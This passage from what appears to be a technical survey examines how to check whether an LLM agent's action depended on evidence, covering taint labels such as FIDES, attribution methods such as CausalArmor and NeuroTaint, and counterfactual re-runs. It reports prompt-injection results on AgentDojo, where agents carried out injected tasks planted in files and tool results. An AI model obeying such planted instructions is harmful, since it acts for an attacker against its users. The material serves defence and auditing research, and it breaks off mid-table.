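In step 3, the request inherits the labels of everything in the model's context. Costa and colleagues chose this rule because nobody can yet trace labels precisely through a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, other companies and several universities, also calls this an open problem, because a model mixes all its inputs together. Denning describes 1970s computer systems that applied a similar rule to whole programs, letting a program write only to places cleared for everything it could read. Some newer methods try to give a model's output the labels of only the inputs that influenced it, but they must first identify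 those inputs.

### What the FIDES guarantee leaves out

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce two sorts of property. The first, *safety*, covers rules that the harness can enforce by stopping a run just before it breaks them, such as "no refund over $100 without a manager's approval". The second, *explicit secrecy*, holds if repeating the agent's actual sequence of tool calls, with the same arguments, always gives the same public results on a database that differs from the original only in its confidential data.

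Suppose C2's status is confidential and the list of issued refunds is public. The agent reads the status "duplicate" and requests a refund of $49.99 for C2. If we apply the same request to a database in which the status is "not a duplicate", the payment system issues the same refund, because it doesn't check the status. The list of refunds is therefore unchanged, and explicit secrecy holds. It holds whether the agent barely reacts to the status or would never have requested the refund had the status been "not a duplicate". The test can't distinguish these agents because it keeps the agent's choices fixed, and a verification step is supposed to affect those choices.

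Costa and colleagues deliberately leave implicit flows out of this guarantee. They argue that enforcing full noninterference would in effect forbid every call that might write public data after any call that might have read confidential data. Under that rule, the agent in our example could never issue a refund after opening the record.

The policy check in step 4 is stricter in one respect, because it covers the label on the decision to act as well as the labels on the arguments. It therefore blocks a refund that the model requested after reading untrusted text. But the decision's label also comes from the whole conversation, so it shows only that the text could have influenced the decision.

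### Results on AgentDojo

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated environments for office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 tasks that an attacker might inject. The researchers paired each user task with every attack in the same environment. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, a basic agent carried out the injected task in 152 pairings, and FIDES did so in 21. With the checks on, neither agent carried out any injected tasks. These counts exclude cases that the researchers reviewed by hand and judged not to be real successes, such as attacks that the benchmark counted even though the harness had blocked the call.

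The perfect score depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so no attack could arrive in a field marked as trusted. An operator who doesn't know where attacks will appear has to guess which fields to trust, and the guarantee depends on those guesses being right.

The checks also stopped a great deal of legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack:

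| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average. It did better because it keeps untrusted data in variables hidden from the model, so the conversation stays trusted for longer. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, the difference was 16 points.

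The basic agent's fall from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking illustrates how little a label reveals. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow what it says. Once the agent has read the file, the conversation is labeled untrusted and the harness blocks most banking actions. The label would be the same whether the agent was paying a bill as the user asked, obeying an instruction that an attacker planted in the file, or ignoring the file altogether.

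### The same label on used and ignored records

To use labels for verification, we can let them name the sources of the data, as in Denning's sets of categories. Joining two labels then means listing every source in either of them. Suppose that the refund agent starts with the shop's instructions and the customer's message, and may then open C2's record. The table compares an agent that never opens the record with two of the invented agents from earlier. Dependence is the difference in refund rates between the statuses "duplicate" and "not a duplicate":

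| Agent | Label on the refund request | Dependence on the status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never opens the record | instructions, customer | 0 points |
| Opens it but barely reacts | instructions, customer, C2's record | 5 points |
| Opens it and refunds unless the status is negative | instructions, customer, C2's record | 93 points |

The label distinguishes the first agent from the other two, but not the second from the third. Finer labels would not help. If the harness labelled the status field separately from the amount and the date, the refunds from both agents that opened the record would still carry the status field's label, because the field was in both prompts.

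*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about using this kind of tracker on agents that write research reports. The tracker flags the route from a web page to a report even if none of the page's sensitive content ends up in the report. The survey by Wang and colleagues deals with this by recording such a route as only a "candidate" link between a piece of evidence and a claim, unless something else shows that the evidence supports or contradicts the claim.

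### Label creep

Labels become even less informative as a run continues. The join can add a source to a label but never remove one, so the labels on later results tend to include more sources. Sabelfeld and Myers call this *label creep* and say it makes labelling at run time too restrictive to be generally useful. An agent is especially prone to it because each new request to the model usually contains the whole conversation so far. If a single agent opens a sensitive record on the third of 20 tool calls and keeps the label, the remaining 17 calls all run under it. By the end of a long task, an action's label may well include every record the agent opened.

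*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of how far dividing work among several agents can limit label creep. The simulation used no language models. It generated random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls and divided the calls among agents that could pass results to one another. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, and any agent that received labelled data kept the label for the rest of the task. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it.

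The way the agents were connected changed the share of affected calls, because agents that only pass messages along also pick up labels. The baseline was an ideal arrangement in which agents had direct links wherever one needed another's results. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of affected calls was about 5 percentage points above the ideal when all messages went through a central coordinator, and about 3 points above it when the agents formed a ring. Linking every agent to every other matched the ideal. Using more agents also reduced the share of affected calls, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few specialized agents.

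But more links mean more places where the harness has to check labels. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. Labels also kept spreading in the ideal arrangement, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers will need safe ways to remove them.

Dividing the work among agents helps verification because some of them never receive the record. Their actions can lack the record's label, whereas if a single agent did all the work, everything it did after opening the record would carry the label.

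### Showing that the agent did not use a record

A missing label can prove that a check had no effect, and Costa and colleagues found an example. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if the account shows a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the model the transaction amounts and dates, which it treated as trusted, but withheld the untrusted subject lines unless the model asked for them. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading any subject lines.

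The harness allowed the change because the conversation was still trusted. No untrusted text had influenced the action, so nothing had gone wrong in terms of security. But if the user had expected the agent to read the subject lines before deciding, the trusted label would prove that it hadn't. Costa and colleagues describe this as a task that the harness should have blocked, and that succeeded only because the model made an incorrect decision.

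The researchers call a task *data dependent* if no single sequence of tool calls and final response would be right for every state of the database. One example is a refund that should happen only when the status is "duplicate". About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks were data dependent. One version of the agent never saw untrusted data, yet it completed some tasks that were supposed to require reading it. The researchers attribute this partly to gaps in the benchmark's scoring and to tasks where stopping was the right thing to do. In other cases the model guessed the right arguments, so the outcome was correct even though the evidence could not have influenced it.

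A person reading a trace can sometimes tell that a record did not influence an action because the agent never looked it up. Taint labels make this easier in long runs because they also follow information through summaries, saved notes and messages between agents. The absence of a label rules out influence only if the tracker covers every route by which the record could have affected the action, and it could miss several.

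Memory is one place where labels can be lost. Suppose the agent opens C2's record on Monday and saves a note that the customer was charged twice. On Thursday it reads the note and issues the refund. If the harness stored the note without its label, the refund will appear unrelated to the record. Cai and colleagues point out that labels held only during a session are lost this way unless the system saves them with the stored content.

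Dependence can also pass through an action that an agent doesn't take. Suppose a screening agent reads C2's record and puts a hold on the customer's account only if the status is "not a duplicate". The status is "duplicate", so it leaves the account alone, and a second agent finds no hold and issues the refund. That refund depended on the record, but the screening agent wrote nothing to the account, so taint tracking had no new data to label. This is the same problem as the untouched variable b in Denning's example, and explicit secrecy doesn't cover it.

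The harness can also create an untracked route when it shortens a long conversation. As in the earlier example, a very long record may push the shop's refund policy out of the prompt and so lead to a refund. If the harness later drops the record too and works out a new label from the remaining text, the refund will lack the record's label even though the record's length caused the refund. FIDES avoids this mistake because it never lowers the conversation's label. Sabelfeld and Myers warn that any lowering of such a label can hide an implicit flow. We can therefore be certain that an unlabelled action was free of the record's influence only if the harness never lowers the label, which leads to label creep.

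The labels must also be fine enough for the question. Suppose the harness truncates a long record and drops the status. If the whole record has one label, the refund will still have that label. If each field has its own label and the harness passes on only the labels of the fields it gives the agent, the refund will lack the status label, which shows that the agent never saw the status in that record.

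### Measuring influence in bits

Ordinary tainting shows only whether a route exists from an input to an output. Some security researchers have tried to measure how much influence the input has, in a field called *quantitative information flow*. *Quantitative Information Flow as Network Flow Capacity* (McCamant and Ernst, 2007) treats the program as a network and calculates the maximum amount of information that could flow through it, including through branches.

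Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009) measure influence by how many different outputs an input can produce:

influence = log₂(number of outputs that changing the input can produce)

An input that can set a 32-bit memory address to any value has 32 bits of influence over it, while an input that can only choose between two addresses has 1 bit. An ordinary taint tracker would give the address the same label in both cases, although an attacker could do far more in the first.

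If an agent were deterministic, a score above zero would prove that some change to the record could change its action, though that change might be a very strange one. If C2's record contained a paragraph ordering the agent never to issue refunds, the agent might obey, and the score would be 1 bit even if the agent ignored the status field. Counting such inputs makes sense in security, because an attacker can choose them. Someone testing a refund check should let only the status vary, so that the score measures dependence on the fact the check was meant to establish.

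FIDES uses the same idea to decide when untrusted information is safe enough. A separate model, which can't call any tools, reads an untrusted text and may answer only "true" or "false", so the text can influence the answer by at most 1 bit. The label records this restriction, and a policy can then allow the answer to affect a consequential action. Costa and colleagues consider this exception reasonable because an attacker can do little with 1 bit. But the decision whether to issue a refund is also only 1 bit, so a status check could never influence it by more than the amount a security policy can safely allow.

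Because a language model's output is partly random, an agent may issue or refuse a refund whatever the status is, and counting the possible outcomes won't distinguish one agent from another. The usual solution is to measure *mutual information*, which takes account of how likely each outcome is:

I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R | S)

Here S is the status and R is whether the agent issues the refund. H(R) is the uncertainty about the refund, in bits, and H(R | S) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the status. Suppose that half of all reported charges are real duplicates. The mutual information is then about 0.79 bits for the agent with refund rates of 95% and 2%, and about 0.007 bits for the agent with rates of 95% and 90%. Both agents' refunds have the same taint label, but the first agent's decisions contain more than a hundred times as much information about the status.

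Clarkson and Schneider define several measures of this kind. *Contamination* is the amount of untrusted information that reaches a trusted output, so influence counts as damage. *Channel suppression* is the amount of information about a noisy channel's input that is missing from its output, which is closer to what we need for verification. We can treat the agent as a noisy channel whose input is the status, which contains 1 bit, and whose output is the refund decision. About 0.99 bits are missing from the decisions of the agent that barely reacts to the status, and about 0.21 bits from those of the agent that refunds unless the status is negative.

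Mutual information doesn't show the direction of an effect, though. The earlier agent that refunds more often when the status is negative (80% versus 60%) scores about 0.035 bits, roughly five times the score of the agent with rates of 95% and 90%. Calculating any of these scores also requires the refund rates, which taint labels don't provide.

*GIF* (2026) tries to measure the flow of information through the language model itself. It calculates how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in each part of the input, and uses this to estimate how much information could pass from that part to the output. If the result for a passage is zero, the tracker can leave that passage's label off the output even though the model read it. This would extend what taint tracking can prove, because ordinary labels let us rule out a record's influence only if nothing derived from it reached the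 model. However, the guarantee applies only to inputs close to the original, and replacing "duplicate" with "not a duplicate" may be too large a change for it to cover.

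## Tracing an action back to the steps that influenced it

A taint label treats all the records an agent has read the same way. *Attribution* methods start from a finished action, such as the refund for C2, and score each earlier part of the trace by how much it seems to have influenced that action. A shop would want C2's record to score high and a stored memory about an unrelated parcel to score low.

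Most of these methods use a language model to score existing text. Given a prompt and a finished refund request, the model can calculate how likely it was to produce exactly that request. This takes one pass through the network and no sampling, so it uses much less compute than running the agent again.

### Deleting one part at a time

The simplest method is *leave-one-out*. Delete one component of the prompt, score the same action again, and see how far its probability falls. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, write the score as

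Δ_X(a) = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C \ X)

where *a* is the action, C is everything in the prompt, and C \ X is the same prompt without component X. A positive score means that the component made the action more likely, and a negative one that it made the action less likely.

To apply this to the three invented refund agents, suppose every refund request has the same wording, so its probability equals the refund rate. For the agent that refunds only if the status is positive, deleting the record lowers the rate from 95% to 8%, so the record scores log(95/8), or about 2.47. For the agent that barely reacts, the rate falls from 95% to 93% and the record scores 0.02. The record also scores 0.02 for the agent that refunds unless the status is negative, so leave-one-out, like any test that only removes evidence, can't distinguish these last two agents.

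The logarithm also doesn't show how likely the action was. A fall from 95% to 9.5% and a fall from 0.95% to 0.095% both score 2.3.

Leave-one-out also keeps whatever the agent wrote after reading the deleted record, whereas the measure of dependence used so far has the model regenerate everything after the lookup. If the agent wrote "the record shows a duplicate charge" before requesting the refund, that sentence is still in the prompt, so the record may score close to zero even though it caused the sentence.

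Results from CausalArmor, a defence against prompt injection, suggest that reasoning left over from an attack can affect an agent's later actions. When CausalArmor flags a tool result as suspicious, it has a language model remove the injected instructions, erases the reasoning that the agent wrote afterwards, and asks the agent for a new action. With these steps, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time on average. When the reasoning was left in place, they succeeded 1.75% of the time, because the agent sometimes picked up the attacker's instruction again from that reasoning.

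### Other ways to score a trace

Qian and colleagues reveal the trace to the model one component at a time, rather than deleting components, and record how much each addition raises the log-probability of the final action. They then take the components with the largest gains and score each sentence in them by adding the leave-one-out drop to a second quantity, which compares the action's log-probability given that sentence alone with its log-probability given the full history up to that point.

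They tried this with Llama-3.1-70B on eight traces they had constructed. In one, a family finance assistant told to be very frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest score went to an earlier message about how the user had ignored the assistant's advice, bought an expensive laptop, and found that it saved money and brought in extra income.

When evidence is redundant, adding components gives different scores from deleting them. In the earlier example of overdetermination, the agent refunds in 95% of runs with one or both of the processor's record and the order log, and in 10% with neither. Leave-one-out gives both records a score of zero. The incremental method gives the record the agent read first a score of log(95/10), or 2.25, and the other a score of zero.

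Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, deal with redundancy better by deleting several parts at once. ContextCite works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the sentences in the prompt and delete the rest.
2. Score the original response given the shortened prompt.
3. Repeat this a few dozen times.
4. Fit a simple *surrogate model* that predicts the response's probability from which sentences were present.

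The surrogate is linear:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here *p* is the probability of the response, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is that sentence's attribution score. LASSO, the fitting procedure, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the task because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences.

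Some of the random deletions remove both redundant records, so the surrogate can detect their joint effect. If we fit the line to all four combinations without LASSO's shrinkage, each record gets a weight of about 2.57, half the total effect. But the line still describes the agent poorly, because it predicts a refund rate of 29% with neither record, when the real rate is 10%.

A third approach uses gradients. A model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, and one backward pass through the network calculates how sensitive the action's log-probability is to small changes in all of those numbers. Adding up the sizes of the sensitivities within each part of the prompt gives that part's score. This is fast, but it requires the model's weights, and like *GIF*, it measures only the response to small changes. The usual score also ignores the signs of the sensitivities, so it doesn't distinguish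 evidence that encouraged the refund from evidence that discouraged it.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, compared the cost of these methods on the same set of agent actions, using two small models among others to do the scoring:

| Method | Passes per action | Seconds, Qwen3.5-2B | Seconds, Granite 3.3-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
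| ContextCite | 64 forward | 9.9 | 16.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 41 forward on average | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Incremental score | 41 forward on average | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Liu and colleagues' gradient method | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Leave-one-out takes more computation as the number of components in the trace grows, while the gradient method takes the same number of passes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes another method that saves computation. Instead of fitting a new surrogate for every response, as ContextCite does, it learns a single surrogate that uses the model's attention weights to predict the effects of deletions. Attributing a new response then takes little extra computation.

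### Dropping labels the output does not need

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) uses deletion to reduce label creep. Its method looks for a smaller set of documents that would have made the same output nearly as likely and drops the labels of the others, whereas FIDES keeps the labels of everything in the prompt.

When a prompt contains trusted and untrusted documents, the method deletes all the untrusted ones and scores the original output again. If the output's *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, rises by no more than a chosen tolerance λ, the untrusted documents weren't needed. With more than two labels, the method searches down from the full set through less restrictive labels and abandons any branch where the output becomes too unlikely.

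The score alone doesn't make it safe to drop a label, since an attacker might fool it. So the last step reruns the model on the reduced prompt and returns the new output instead of the old one. The new output can't depend on the deleted documents, because the model never received them. This holds even if the search chose the wrong documents, although the new answer may then be worse.

A dropped label therefore describes the new output better than it describes the original. If the agent refunds C2 again after the harness deletes C2's record, the second refund did not depend on that record, though the first may have. A label that survives is more informative than an ordinary taint label. With only two labels, "untrusted" remains on the output only if deleting all the untrusted documents made the original output noticeably less likely.

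The search can also return more than one result. In one of the researchers' examples, answering a question requires the social security numbers and birth dates of two people. Document A has both facts about the first person. Documents B and C each have one fact about the second, and D has both. A, B and C together are enough to answer the question, and so are A and D. The method should return both sets, but it can't show which one the model used.

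On 64 synthetic questions of this kind, each with 14 documents and therefore 16,384 possible subsets, the method found exactly the right sets 86% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, when asked which documents had influenced the answer, identified exactly the right sets 13% of the time. On questions about news articles with two labels, the method was right 75% of the time. It improved the label in 57% of the cases where that was possible, but in some other cases it dropped the label of an article that the answer needed.

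"Right" here means that the documents contained the facts in the answer. For most tests, Siddiqui and colleagues also scored a reference answer from the dataset instead of one the model had written. The results therefore show that the method can find documents sufficient for a given answer, but they provide little evidence about which documents influenced an answer the model actually produced.

### NeuroTaint: similarity first, then a judge

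Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint system audits finished traces for influence from untrusted sources. It represents each trace as a graph, with a node for each tool call and labelled links that record where data came from. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the label with it, so the graph can connect a saved note to an action the agent takes days later.

For each consequential action, it first checks whether the action's arguments resemble anything from a source that could have reached it. There are four checks:

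1. NeuroTaint adds a unique random code to tool results where it can, and looks for that code in the action.
2. It measures how much text the source and the action share in the same order.
3. It compares their meanings using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. It repeats the comparison on small chunks of the source, in case the relevant passage is buried in a long page.

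The random code works like the refund identifier discussed earlier. The other three checks show only that the texts are alike.

If all four checks find nothing, NeuroTaint tests for implicit flow. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and checks whether the agent would still have made the call.

As documented, this test has a language model predict what the agent would do and doesn't run the agent again. Cai and colleagues do write in one example that the analyzer "re-queries the agent". But the prompt they print shows a language model both versions of the history and asks whether the agent would "still invoke" the tool with these arguments. The model answers yes or no, with a self-reported confidence score. They also attribute these queries to an "auditor-side LLM" and describe NeuroTaint as working offline on completed traces.

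In the refund example, the agent that barely reacts to the record and the agent that waits for proof can leave identical traces. The judge would then receive the same prompt for both and couldn't tell them apart. At best, the judge can predict what a typical agent would have done.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios were designed so that an untrusted source influences the agent's action. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 and FIDES had 0.522. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found. The largest difference was in 140 scenarios designed so that the agent reads an untrusted source and later takes an action that the source does not influence. FIDES flagged 94 of these and NeuroTaint flagged one.

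The false alarms are expected, because FIDES labels possible routes. Its misses are harder to explain, since a tracker that labels everything after an untrusted read should rarely miss a case within one session. In four of the frameworks, the FIDES baseline raised no alarms and so missed all 40 real cases. These misses may be due more to how the baseline was connected than to label tracking.

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the action was about the same topic as the source but was not supposed to come from it. These scenarios most resemble checking an agent's evidence, because a record the agent looked up will nearly always be about the same topic as the action.

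NeuroTaint found 37 of 40 cases of implicit flow. However, the researchers took the correct answers from the design of each scenario, which two of them reviewed along with representative traces, rather than changing the source and re-running the agent. When they replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Claude Opus 4.6 as the acting model, NeuroTaint's detection rate for "real" cases fell from 94% to 55%. They suggest that the stronger model often resisted the attack before it reached the action. Those runs still counted as cases of influence, although the source had probably not caused anything.

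### Using one model to score another

Companies that host models often don't let customers score arbitrary text, and scoring every deletion with a large model would be slow anyway. So researchers often use a smaller open model as a *proxy*. CausalArmor does this while the agent is running. Whenever the agent requests a consequential action, a proxy scores that action given the full prompt, the prompt without the user's request, and the prompt without each untrusted tool result in turn. CausalArmor steps in if

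Δ_result > Δ_request − τ

where both scores are averages per piece of text and τ controls how cautious the system is. At the default setting, τ = 0, it steps in whenever a tool result influenced the action more than the user did.

In a test with an attacker who could read the conversation and adapt, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% of the time with CausalArmor. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. An injected command is easy to detect this way because it pushes the agent towards something the user never asked for. But CausalArmor could also flag a refund that properly waits for C2's record, since that record should strongly influence the decision.

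Kim and colleagues couldn't calculate leave-one-out scores for the hosted models at scale, so they judged proxies by how many attacks got through. Most proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught the majority of attacks, and those above 12 billion caught nearly all. They also cite *AttriBoT* (2024), which found a correlation of 0.94 between the leave-one-out scores of models that differed tenfold in size. *AttriBoT* also found that smaller proxies produced scores less faithful to the target model's.

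A proxy may well be good enough for finding injected commands, which tend to affect many models similarly. How much weight an agent gives to a status field is more likely to vary between models, or even to change after an update. If we use a proxy to score the identical traces of the two refund agents, C2's record gets the same score in both. The score measures how the record would affect the proxy, so it can't show that one of the acting models ignored the record.

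### One action, several questions

In making the refund request, the agent chose to issue a refund instead of writing back, and it chose charge C2 and an amount. Each choice may have a different origin. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The decision to cancel depends on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first request.

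The arithmetic of leave-one-out shows why one score for the whole action can mislead. The log-probability of a refund request is a sum:

log P(request) = log P(refund) + log P(identifier | refund) + log P(amount | refund, identifier)

Suppose C2's ten-character identifier appears only in its record. The model copies the identifier almost perfectly when the record is in the prompt, but otherwise has only about a 1 in 3.7 × 10¹⁵ chance of guessing it, so the identifier alone adds about 35.8 to the record's score. The decision to refund adds 0.02 for the agent that barely reacts to the status, for a total of about 35.9, and 2.47 for the agent that waits for proof, for a total of about 38.3. Both totals are large and similar because nearly all of each score reflects where the identifier came from.

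To trace the decision to call the refund tool, we have to score only the part of the request that names the tool. ContextCite allows this because it can attribute any selected part of a response, given the text before that part.

Liu and colleagues include a specific question about the action as an explicit input, such as which policy governed it or where an argument's value came from. Their benchmark, A3Bench, has 1,396 of these questions about actions by GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B. For each question, annotators marked one earlier step as the source, along with any steps that carried its information forward.

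The method turns the question into a choice between the agent's actual action and an alternative. If the question is about a ZIP code, the alternative doesn't commit to that ZIP code. A proxy model makes the choice, and the gradient measures how sensitive its preference is to each part of the trace. The method also gives extra weight to text that resembles the question. The full system uses three small proxies and accepts their answer if they agree on the most likely source. Otherwise, a slightly larger model picks from their top candidates.

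The ranking of steps depends on the question asked. Liu and colleagues scored each ranking 1 if the correct source step came first, ½ if it came second, and so on. When they asked a different kind of question about the same trace and action, the average score for the original question's source step fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The average score for the new question's source step was 0.70.

On 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's actions, the system found the annotated source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models that read the whole trace and answered directly, managed 60.4%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the average conceals large differences between types of question (percentages):

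| Question about the action | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which policy governed it? | 85.9 | 54.3 |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Where did an argument's value come from? | 36.5 | 67.7 |
| What led to the unsafe behaviour? | 94.8 | 98.8 |

The system did worst on questions about argument values, where a much simpler method might have worked. In one case, a customer asked an agent to find her new address in her order history. A tool returned an order with the ZIP code 77242, and the agent used it to update another order and then her account. When asked where the ZIP code came from, the system picked the order update instead of the tool's response. In nearly three-quarters of its mistakes on such questions, the system likewise picked a later mention of the value. A text search for the first appearance of "77242" would have found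 the right step.

### What counts as the right answer

A3Bench tests whether a system agrees with people about what the trace shows. GPT-5.6 proposed the annotations, and people with long experience of agents checked them. Liu and colleagues describe the result as "distinct from causal attribution over the acting model's internal computation."

Even when the question is only how to read the trace, the source of an action is sometimes debatable. At least one reviewer questioned the marked source in 246 of the 1,396 cases (17.6%). Liu and colleagues attributed all of these disagreements to plausible alternative interpretations, and the reviewers then agreed on one source for each case. Excluding the disputed cases didn't change which system ranked first.

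The results for the questions about Qwen3.5-9B are more troubling. Because its weights are public, the researchers could use the acting model itself to do the scoring. Two Granite models, which were much less likely to take the same actions, ranked the annotated sources higher than Qwen3.5-9B did. Liu and colleagues take this as support for using proxies. But if the annotations recorded what had influenced Qwen3.5-9B, we would expect its own sensitivities to be the better guide. Granite's gradients may be less noisy, or the annotations may reflect what a sensible reader would consider important, and Granite's sensitivities may happen to match this better.

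Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, ran into a related difficulty with a benchmark of 1,351 traces. A language model labeled one "primary" cause in each trace, and the labels then went through a second language-model check and human review. Overall, leave-one-out ranked this cause first in 53.7% of traces and the incremental method in 36.9%, but which method did better depended on the kind of action. Leave-one-out led by 69.7% to 15.4% when the agent refused something unsafe, while the incremental method led by 62.1% to 37.2% when the agent did what the user wanted.

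Causes were harder to find when they were further from the action. When at least one other step separated the cause from an action the user wanted, leave-one-out found the cause only 12.0% of the time. One likely reason is that the agent's later messages and tool calls already reflect the user's request, so deleting the original request no longer makes much difference. Leave-one-out would then be correct about the effect of the deletion even though the annotators correctly identified where the task came from, so marking one of them wrong doesn't show which better explains the action. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some traces may have other plausible explanations.

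Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested scores more directly by deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the response fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of other random deletions. These tests don't depend on anyone's reading of the text, but they require a model that can compute the response's probability given the shortened prompts. Like leave-one-out, they measure only the effect of removing text. Neither agent benchmark uses even this kind of test. A3Bench's 64.5% is how often the system chose the step that a careful reader would have chosen. For C2's refund, a careful reader would choose the record whether or not the agent had used it.

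## Re-running the agent with the evidence changed

We can find out whether the refund for C2 depended on the status in its record by changing the status and letting the agent decide again. This is a *counterfactual test*. Attribution methods score an action the agent has already produced, and often use a different model to do the scoring. In a counterfactual test, the acting agent produces new actions, so two agents that left identical traces can give different results.

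Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should run such a test or use a method validated against one. They had two language-model coders review 41 papers on why agents fail. One found a single paper that restored an agent's situation partway through a run and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

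### The procedure

For the refund agent, the test goes like this:

1. Stop a run when the lookup has returned C2's record but the model has not yet received it. Save the prompt, the shop's database and the state of any other software the agent can affect.
2. Make many copies of this saved state. Leave the record alone in half of them, and change the status to "not a duplicate" in the other half.
3. Let the same agent continue from each copy until it finishes, with a simulated payment system so that no money moves.
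4. Subtract the refund rate in the second group from the refund rate in the first.

The result estimates P(refund | h, e) − P(refund | h, e′). The agent writes everything after the record again, including its reasoning.

The unchanged group is needed even though we already have the original run, because an agent that succeeded once can fail when re-run from the same state. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can make another agent's failed run succeed by replacing one action. They restore a simulated back office to its exact earlier state, check that every observation comes out the same, and let the agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of a placebo, in which they replay the agent's original action. When they tried the placebo on 65 runs that had originally succeeded, 24 of them succeeded in fewer than four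 of the five replays. Without a placebo, anyone comparing altered runs with the originals would have blamed the alteration for those failures.

The altered record also has to stay altered if the agent reads it again. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, showed an agent an out-of-date observation, or none, while leaving its simulated household unchanged. If the agent looked again, it received the current observation. This suited their study of how agents recover from errors. In a refund test, though, an agent that reopened C2's record would find the original status and might issue the refund after all, so the test would understate how much the refund depended on the status. It is safer to change the status in the copied database, along with anything calculated from it.

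Afterwards, the tester should check in the new traces whether the altered status reached the model. If the harness cut it off, the refund rates will be the same in both groups because of the harness, not because of how the model uses evidence.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the true refund rates are p₁ with the original record and p₂ with the altered one, and p̄ is their average. The number of runs needed in each group is roughly

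n ≈ [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that if the record has no effect, the test will wrongly report one about 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that if the rates really are p₁ and p₂, the test will detect the difference 80% of the time. The gap between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs:

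| Refund rates | Runs per group |
| --- | --- |
| 95% and 2% | 5 |
| 90% and 50% | 20 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 95% and 90% | 435 |

(The formula is unreliable for very small groups, so the first row uses an exact calculation.)

A few runs are therefore enough to recognize the agent that refunds unless the status is negative. Detecting any reaction in the agent that barely responds to the record takes hundreds of runs, though a shop may not care about a difference that small.

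Showing that an agent ignores a record takes many runs. If the agent issues the refund in 18 of 20 runs with each status, the estimated dependence is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +19 percentage points. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points takes about 280 runs with each status.

We also have to decide how to divide the runs among cases. If we run the agent 200 times from one customer's saved history, we learn a lot about that customer's refund but little about anyone else's. Running it once for each of 200 customers gives the average dependence across customers, but an average of 50 points could mean that every refund depends partly on the record or that half depend on it completely. Most of the studies below use many cases and only a few runs of each.

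Testing two alterations to each of three records with 200 runs per group takes 1,400 runs, including the unchanged group. That is too many to justify for a single refund of $49.99. The test makes more sense before a shop releases an agent that will handle thousands of refunds, but a change to the model or its instructions could make the results out of date.

### Removing the evidence or replacing it

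Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared what happens when a tool returns nothing useful with what happens when it returns something wrong. Their agents answered questions by searching a Wikipedia-like collection. The researchers kept the prompt, the tools and the agent loop the same, and changed only what the searches returned. In one condition the results were correct, in another the tool withheld them, and in the third it returned paragraphs from other pages. They also tried this with a calculator on school mathematics problems. The table gives the scores out of 100:

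| Task | Model | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
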